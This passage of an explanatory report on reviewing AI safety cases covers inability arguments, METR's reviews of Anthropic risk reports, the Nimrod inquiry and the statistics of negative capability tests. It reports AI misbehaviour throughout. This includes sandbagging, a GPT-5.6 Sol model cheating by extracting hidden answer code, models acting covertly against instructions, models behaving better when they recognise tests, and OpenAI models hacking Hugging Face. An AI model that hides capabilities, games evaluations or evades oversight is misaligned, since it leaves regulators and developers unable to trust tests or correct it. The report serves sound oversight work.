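Inability is the simplest of the three to argue, and Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly relied on it. They also described attacks by models acting on their own as speculative. Less than two years later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. The developer of such a model can't credibly claim that the model is unable to hack, and would have to argue from control or trustworthiness instead.

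### The argument for Model M

The regulator approved Model M on an inability argument. Written out premise by premise, it looks like this:

1. The simulated network attack stands for the threat: a model that could carry out a real attack, or help someone carry one out, could also complete the simulated one.
2. Model M failed the simulated attack in all 30 attempts.
3. The testers' elicitation was strong enough to bring out the capability if Model M had it.
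4. Users will not get more out of Model M than the testers did.
5. Therefore, Model M adds no unacceptable risk.

The reviewer can test each premise by looking for defeaters.

Premise 1 fails if an attacker could succeed without the skills that the exercise measures. For example, an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password doesn't need those skills. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that success at the test task has to be necessary for success at the dangerous task.

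Goemans and colleagues list other defeaters for this step. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model performs badly on. Scores for separate skills may not show what a model can do when it combines them. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know what to test for. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking outsiders to validate the tasks and consulting national cybersecurity authorities about threats that aren't public. A reviewer of the Model M decision would look for a recorded reason for choosing this particular network.

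Premise 2 is a matter of record, but someone may have run or scored the test wrongly, for instance by counting refusals as failures.

Premise 3 could be false because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. How hard the testers need to try depends on the attacker. A few well-written prompts may be enough if the concern is amateurs. If the concern is government hackers, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to give the model tools and supporting software, train it further on relevant examples, and continue until more effort brings little improvement. Model M's testers gave it an hour and no web access.

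Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. As a check, they proposed training a model further on examples of successful attacks, which would probably reveal any skill it was hiding. They acknowledged that this check can fail, for instance if the examples don't suit the way the model would solve the task.

Premise 4 is a prediction. Some attackers have resources that testers lack, such as a government's private database of security flaws. Others may find a better way to use the model after its release and keep it secret. The template allows for this with a cautious threshold. The developer treats a model as dangerous at a score well below the one that would worry it, which leaves room for users to get better results than the testers did. The file shows no such margin for Model M, because the report doesn't say how far the model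 got before it failed. The launch plan is also a defeater, since it gives customers web access and longer runs.

### Gaps in the logic and weak evidence

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises cover only network attacks and Model M might be dangerous in other areas, such as biology. Repeating the network test wouldn't fill this gap. The regulator has to either narrow the conclusion to network attacks or add a premise about other harms and find evidence for it.

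A reviewer can find such deductive gaps by assuming every premise is true and then trying to describe a situation in which the conclusion is false. If there is none, the reviewer still has to check how well the evidence supports each premise. Doubts about whether one hour was long enough for the test are part of this second check. The regulator could resolve them by running longer tests, or it could make a weaker claim.

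A judge with no technical training could find the missing premise about biological weapons, but would probably need an expert to assess whether an hour was enough.

Side-claims are easy to misjudge because some are true by definition and others only look that way. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so the claim that the two groups cover all attacks needs no evidence. They also assume that insufficient effort and sandbagging cover all the main ways elicitation can fall short. This claim looks similar but could be false, and they say that the template offers no evidence for it.

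Goemans and colleagues also note that their template treats each claim as true if the developer has substantiated it. They suggest giving each claim a probability instead. If the regulator is 90% sure of each of Model M's four premises and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the doubts are related, it could be from 60% to 90%. Model M could be harmless even if a premise is false, so these figures measure the strength of the argument rather than the safety of the model. A regulator that was fairly confident of each premise could easily write "we are confident" about the conclusion without noticing how much less likely it is that all the premises are true.

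### Declaring the assumptions

The reviewer had to reconstruct most of Model M's argument. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulation to make developers set out such arguments themselves. A developer would publish the assumptions behind its evaluations, except where this would help attackers, and justify each one. Outside experts would then assess the justifications.

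They list three assumptions for a model that already exists:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited what the model can do.

The second and third correspond to premises 1 and 3 for Model M. The first is the coverage problem again.

Barnett and Thiergart add seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. Developers who make such predictions look for precursors, simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for someone to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous way to justify that assumption at present. A regulator would be relying on it too if it approved Model M together with all its updates for the next year.

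Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for human misuse than about testing for harm by models that act on their own. For misuse, testers can compare what a model offers with what criminals already know and can do. A model acting on its own might use a method that no person has thought of, so its failure on a test designed around human methods would prove little. Testers would also have to bring out nearly everything the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could show that they had.

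Under the proposal, if a developer can't justify its assumptions, regulators should draw no conclusions beyond the specific tests and should halt development. This rule is severe because, by the paper's own account, many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present. Applied literally, it would probably stop most work on frontier models. One possible reply is that nobody should build something potentially catastrophic on assumptions that nobody can defend. A legislature could also require developers to declare their assumptions without adopting the rule for unjustified ones. Reviewers would then have much less to reconstruct, even if a weak assumption led only to further tests or a limited release.

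Later work has taken up both ideas to some extent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the cyber template, and Google DeepMind's argument that its model was incapable of scheming was also an inability argument. The evaluator METR has used something close to declared assumptions. When it reviewed a report by Anthropic in 2025, it first asked the company to confirm a list of statements that METR expected its assessment to depend on. It had done the same with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5.

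### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR divided the argument into its main claims and rated each one on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed.

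METR used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen from the model, and that Anthropic knew of no reason why the test results would be especially misleading. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. It had done only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

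The checklist turned up at least one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which reviewers use as evidence of what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An ordinary report might have left the assumption unstated, and nobody would have thought to check it.

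METR reviewed two further Anthropic reports in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the danger that the same model, or a weaker one, could automate scientific research and so speed up dangerous technology. METR accepted the main conclusion each time, but it had more doubts about the support for it in 2026:

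| Anthropic's report | Conclusion that METR accepted | METR's view of the support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | The risk is very low | Adequate overall, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The risk is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak without more analysis and experiments |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 and weaker models (February 2026) | The risk is very low | The report's evidence is inadequate to establish the conclusion |

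In the second review, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests.

The report on automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's relevant tests. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low.

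Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. (This was the summary in which it had miscounted a missing answer.) METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic might also have learned something from the people who gave the lowest answer, since some of them could have misread the question too.

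METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR therefore checked whether the report supported the conclusion, as a procedural reviewer would, and then whether the conclusion was right, as a merits reviewer would. If a US regulator had approved the model on this report alone, a court would have had to disregard METR's later evidence and might well have sent the decision back, even though METR thought the conclusion was right.

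The reviews also improved the reports. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 and 9, and Anthropic addressed many of METR's points by revising its report. According to METR, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It didn't, but a regulator that relies on such a review should know the company had a veto. METR wants future agreements to cover only the redaction of sensitive information.

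### Common faulty steps

METR's criticisms include examples of several mistakes that a reviewer is likely to meet again.

A developer may conclude that a model can't do something because tests haven't shown that it can. Anthropic argued in its 2025 report that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied that the published results didn't include very expensive setups, such as running the model 1,000 times and choosing the most common answer. With enough computing power, Opus 4 might reliably have managed many software tasks of an hour or more. METR called this a minor issue, because such setups were impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below what sabotage would require. The tests supported the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable under ordinary conditions, which was enough for the conclusion in this case but might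 not be in a report on a stronger model.

Another common inference is from results on a benchmark, or any artificial test, to what would happen in the real world. Anthropic cited experiments in which auditors found the problem in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR thought this unsurprising, because the planted behaviours were broad, frequent and easy to trigger. The auditors' success was therefore weak evidence that they would catch something subtle or rare.

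In the report on automated research, Anthropic argued that its model couldn't fully automate AI research, and treated this as an early indicator that it couldn't fully automate research in other dangerous fields either. METR thought this inference was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence on which fields models are likely to automate first.

A developer may also assume that one model version will behave like the last. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 that dangerous goals were very unlikely. METR, which had seen unpublished information on how the two differed in scale and training, thought the changes were too large for the older model's behaviour to offer strong reassurance. It suggested that Anthropic look for earlier cases in which changes of a similar size had made little difference. While measuring the length of tasks that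 each model could complete, METR had found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. It warned that the test setup and the checks for cheating had differed, so the comparison is only rough, but unlike the claim of similarity, it provides some evidence about the newer model.

Several tests can appear to support one another when they share a flaw. Anthropic's search for harmful goals in Opus 4.6 relied heavily on artificial scenarios. METR expected models to be able to recognise such scenarios, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. Hundreds of scenarios could then all produce reassuring results for the same bad reason. Anthropic relied on this assessment in its case against three of the eight routes to sabotage it considered, so this one flaw would weaken the case against all three.

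Suppose that each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If all three would miss it for the same reason, such as giving the model too little time, the chance is still 1 in 10. A reviewer who sees three negative results should therefore ask what could have made all of them wrong at once.

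The last mistake is to rule out the most extreme possibility and conclude that the risk is low. Anthropic's argument on automated research concerned full automation. METR pointed out that a model could carry out all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and that this alone could speed up AI progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had described. A bigger survey on full automation couldn't have fixed the argument, because the conclusion didn't follow from the evidence.

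### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger.

The aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the inquiry as saying that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

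Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described the failure to nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon, when about 40% of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment that contained fuel and very hot pipes. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in writing it, and few of them knew it existed.

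Someone who knew nothing about fuel pipes could have counted the unresolved risks and seen that the conclusion "safe" didn't follow, but noticing the missing fire protection would have required knowing the aircraft.

The 30 years of flying were weaker evidence than they seemed, because fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s and people had come to treat leaks as normal. METR also gave weight to a record of use when it accepted Anthropic's conclusions, saying that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is fair evidence against dangers that would have appeared within weeks, but much weaker evidence against rare ones. A reviewer also has to ask whether anyone was recording near misses.

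Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and how. He recommended that:

- the armed forces or their regulator write them, instead of the manufacturer
- the people who fly and maintain the aircraft have a major role
- the documents be short, accessible, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk
- their name change to "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety

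The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator created after the inquiry. The name was perhaps the least important of the four recommendations not accepted, but the idea behind it is still useful, because someone who sets out to prove a system safe will tend to collect evidence that it is.

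Not all of this transfers to AI. A frontier developer usually builds its model and also runs it, so writing the safety case in-house wouldn't separate the author from the seller. Its staff do know how the model behaves in use, whereas the Nimrod safety case was written largely without that kind of knowledge of the aircraft. A developer's safety case most needs someone to challenge it. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned that a safety case requires one person with the skill to build the argument and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the second is too often missing. Kelly also warned that elaborate diagrams of claims and evidence can give their makers and readers too much confidence. The cyber template comes with diagrams of this kind, and the number of boxes in them doesn't indicate how good the argument is.

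Another of Haddon-Cave's criticisms applies to procedural reviewers too. He found that audits of safety cases tended to look at the process and ignore the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same criticism to an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such an audit of Model M would confirm that a safety case existed, that a manager had signed it and that it cited the test report, but would not reveal that the launch plan gives customers longer runs than the testers allowed.

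## What an inconclusive capability evaluation shows

Model M's 30 failures are inconclusive because a capable model might also have failed with only an hour and no web access. The remedy for an inconclusive result depends on the cause. Running more attempts helps if there were too few, but not if the testers used poor tools every time.

| Cause | How it could affect Model M | What a reviewer should look for |
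| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few attempts | It succeeds once in 100 tries, and the testers made 30 | The range of success rates that fit the result |
| Weak elicitation | It needs four hours, and the testers allowed one | Evidence that the test finds the capability in models that have it |
| A test that is too easy or too short | A later version completes every task, so nobody knows where its limit is | Harder tasks, or a claim of "at least this much" |
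| Disputed scoring | It gets in with a password that the testers left in a file by mistake | The result under each reasonable scoring rule |
| Doubtful link to real harm | The simulated network has no defenders | A reason to think the result carries over |
| A model that recognises tests | It holds back because the network looks artificial | A measure of how recognisable the test is, and of whether this changes what the model does |

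### Zero successes in 30 attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *r* of success and that no attempt affects another. The chance of 30 failures in a row is then (1 − *r*)³⁰. It falls to 5% when *r* is about 9.5%, because

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

This figure is the 95% upper bound on Model M's success rate. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, here 10%. Drug companies use this shortcut, called the rule of three, when a feared side effect hasn't appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require it.

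A rate well below the bound can still be dangerous. If Model M succeeded in 1% of attempts, it would fail 30 times in a row 74% of the time. But a criminal could keep trying, and in 50 attempts the same model would break in at least once 39% of the time. (Against a real network, the failed attempts might alert someone, which would help the defenders.)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful text. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to get that chance below 5%, but the largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100. For a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough. Model M's developer could likewise have brought its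 upper bound down to 1% with 299 failures instead of 30.

The calculation should include only genuine attempts. If the logs showed that Model M had refused to attack in 22 of the 30 runs, the upper bound on its success rate, based on the other 8, would be 31%. The calculation also applies only to the one simulated network used in all 30 runs, so the developer has a sample of one for any claim about networks in general. Even if that network had been chosen at random and the failures proved that Model M could never break into it, the upper bound on the share of networks Model M can break into would be 95%.

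More elaborate statistics don't remove this problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops certificates that bound the chance of an AI agent completing a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. According to the paper, these certificates shouldn't be treated as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that an audit doesn't test, and the number of attempts they certify can change substantially when those assumptions change. A reviewer who finds "95% confidence" in a file should therefore look for the assumptions behind it, starting with whether the attempts were independent and resembled what attackers would do.

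### The chance that the capability is still there

The upper bound describes how often Model M succeeds under test conditions. The regulator also wants to know how likely it is that the model has the capability at all, given that the test didn't find it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer from two numbers. One is *p*, the probability that the regulator gave to the capability before the test. The other is *s*, the chance that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a negative result is

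*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 models can attack a network (*p* = 0.3) and that the test catches 60% of those (*s* = 0.6). It catches 180 and misses 120. The 700 models that can't attack a network also get a clean result, which brings the total to 820. Of those 820, 120 can attack a network. That is 14.6%, about half the original 30%.

The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

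| Probability before the test | After a negative result, if *s* = 0.6 | After a negative result, if *s* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If the starting probability is again 30%, two independent tests that each have an *s* of 0.6 lower it to 6.4%. If the tests share a flaw, so that the second misses every model that the first missed, the probability stays at 14.6%.

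Veterinary authorities use the same formula to decide whether a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species* uses surveys of different animals to estimate the chance that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of the parasite *Echinococcus multilocularis*. Nobody had ever recorded the parasite there, but the researchers still started from a 50% probability of infection, so that any confidence in its absence would have to come from the surveys. An AI regulator could adopt a similarly cautious starting point or argue for a lower one from the results of weaker models. It should record which it did, because if it starts from a 1% probability that the model has the capability, almost any negative test will seem reassuring.

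More attempts raise *s*, but only up to a limit set by the test's design. If a capable Model M would succeed in 1% of attempts, 30 attempts would produce a success only 26% of the time, and a negative result would lower the regulator's estimate only from 30% to 24%. With thousands of attempts, *s* would approach 100%, provided that the set-up allows the model to succeed. If there is a 40% chance that the one-hour limit makes success impossible even for a capable model, *s* can't rise above 60% however often the testers repeat the attack. A negative result then can't lower the regulator's estimate below the 14.6% in the table unless the testers change the test.

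### The biology trial with 153 novices

When a test compares two groups of people, the counterpart of *s* is statistical power, the chance that the test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A large, careful and expensive test can still have little power.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which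 the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Nine successes are far too few for a developer to cite the trial as proof of "no uplift".

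Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few finished that the actual power was much lower. Using the completion rate observed in the internet group, they calculated a power of about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Suppose a regulator initially saw a 30% chance that the models double a novice's odds, and otherwise expected no effect. After a negative result from a test with 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the regulator should still put that chance at about 22%.

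Other results from the trial favour the AI group. More of its members succeeded in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because the main one had so little statistical power.

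Someone arguing that AI is harmless can quote the five successes against four, and someone arguing the opposite can quote the 1.42. A reviewer should ask for the measure that the researchers chose in advance, its interval, and the power to detect the smallest effect that would have worried the regulator. The power figure is often missing because the regulator never decided what effect would worry it. The trial is fairly reassuring about the models that the novices used if the regulator would restrict a model only for a tenfold increase, but it leaves the question open if a doubling would be enough.

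The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined criminal would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Using the models more didn't bring more success in growing cells, so extra practice might not have helped much. But Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested date from mid-2025.

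### How much effort is enough?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a claim that there were none, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The sample size answers only part of this question. In an AI evaluation, thoroughness mostly means elicitation, the effort made to draw out what the model can do. Readers can't tell from a low final score alone whether the elicitation or the model was weak.

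*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of memory error. When other researchers gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a successful test proves a model can do at least that much, but that no evaluation can establish an upper limit, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything the model can do.

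That is true of certainty, but a test that doesn't find a capability can still lower the probability that the model has it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they think current evaluations fall well short of this. The practical question for a reviewer is what evidence the regulator had for its value of *s*. Two kinds of evidence are feasible.

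A curve can show how a model's score changes with effort. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models far larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a cap that was high enough for last year's models may understate what newer ones can do.

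To check whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain between half the budget and the full budget by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3. This gives the gain per tenfold increase in effort, and they treat anything below one percentage point as weak growth. A reviewer could do a similar calculation with Model M's logs. Suppose it had completed 40% of the attack's steps on average after half an hour and 55% after an hour. It was then gaining about 50 points per tenfold increase in time. The regulator couldn't claim that an hour was long enough for the test, although Model M might still fail in ten hours because the curve might flatten.

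The other kind of evidence comes from running the same test on models known to have the capability. If the test finds it in 9 out of 10 of them, the best estimate of *s* is 0.9, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. If a regulator started at a probability of 30%, a negative result could lower it to anywhere from 0.1% to 16%. Such a check also provides little evidence about a capability that no existing model has, or about a new model that hides what it can do.

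### Three and six completed attacks out of ten

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, has published results on a task much like Model M's. In The Last Ones, its simulated company network, a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

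A single success would have been enough to show that the model can carry out this attack. How reliably it can do so is much less clear, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A tester who made fewer attempts might also have missed the capability. At a true rate of 30%, there is a 34% chance that the first three attempts all fail.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The increase from the April version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded 3 times in 10, is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had the same 45% chance of success, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in four. Better evidence comes from AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower,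 which includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

When the model failed in April, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A regulator that had taken the failure as proof of inability would have had to revise its view within weeks. It is also hard to rule out a fault in a simulated attack until a model completes it. Now that Mythos Preview has completed both simulated attacks, another model's failure on them would be stronger evidence of inability, at least under the same conditions.

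Tests can also be too easy to reveal a model's limit. AISI uses a separate set of shorter hacking tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what AISI allows in its simulated networks. AISI says that without this cap, success rates would be too high to calculate the measure. The results support the claim that the model can handle tasks of this kind that take an expert a working day. They don't show whether it would fail at tasks that take a week, and a regulator that needs to know would have to order longer tests.

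The link to real harm is uncertain too. The model starts with a foothold in both simulated networks, which have no active defenders, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Because the evaluation settles only the claim about weakly defended networks, a reviewer needs to check whether a regulator relied on that claim or on one that also covers well-defended networks.

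### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the testers have plenty of data and can't agree on what counts as success. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results, depending on how it treats such attempts:

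| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The middle interval has an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

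The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is how much useful work the model will do, since a stolen answer isn't a working program. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this rule may underestimate the model's skill. Counting cheating as success assumes the model could always have solved the task honestly, which probably overestimates its skill. If the regulator is worried about hacking, the cheating is itself evidence of that ability, because finding a way into hidden files is close to what an attacker does.

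The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

A reviewer should ask for the result under each reasonable scoring rule and check whether the decision depends on the choice. If a regulator restricted models with a time horizon above 8 hours, all three estimates would exceed the threshold, although the interval for the lowest starts at 5 hours. If the threshold were 40 hours, the decision would depend on the scoring rule, and the regulator would have to justify that rule in the file. The regulator should also have chosen the rule before seeing the scores, or at least explain why it didn't.

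METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, and it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a legitimate way to deal with a failed measurement, but the conclusion now depends partly on the developer's own figures and on the assumption that this model didn't depart from the trend, so the reviewer has to check both. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR says the company's review didn't change any of its conclusions.

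### Models that recognise tests

The statistics above assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better, try less hard or exploit the test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

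These scores are sensitive to method. All the judging models tended to classify records produced by Claude as real use, and questions that worked well with one model sometimes worked badly with another. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects where they could. They also had to use public records of real use, which may not reflect what any one company's customers do.

A model may recognise a test when asked but not notice it unprompted, or notice it without acting on it. Li and colleagues say their method gives an upper bound on what models would recognise unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly, and they didn't measure whether models change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and being open to outside manipulation of that behaviour can diverge substantially.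 A high recognition score in the file on Model M would therefore be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't show that the model had held back.

There is evidence that awareness of being tested affects some kinds of behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models acted covertly against instructions less when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. This matters most for evaluations of how a model chooses to behave. In a test of hacking skill, the corresponding worry is that the model deliberately underperforms, which a developer could partly address with the further training discussed under elicitation.

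Testers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in a model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of remarks is weak evidence that it didn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found that it differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six. This kind of analysis requires the model's weights, so a regulator that asked only for API access couldn't have ordered it.

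Repeating a test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. If Model M held back because the simulated network looked artificial, it presumably did so in all 30 attempts and would do so in the next 300. The 9.5% upper bound would still be correct for that simulated network, but it wouldn't apply to real ones. Li and colleagues want developers to report recognition scores next to safety results. Reviewers would then at least know when to doubt such a bound. Evaluators can also decline to draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked too often on being tested.

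### Wording the finding on Model M

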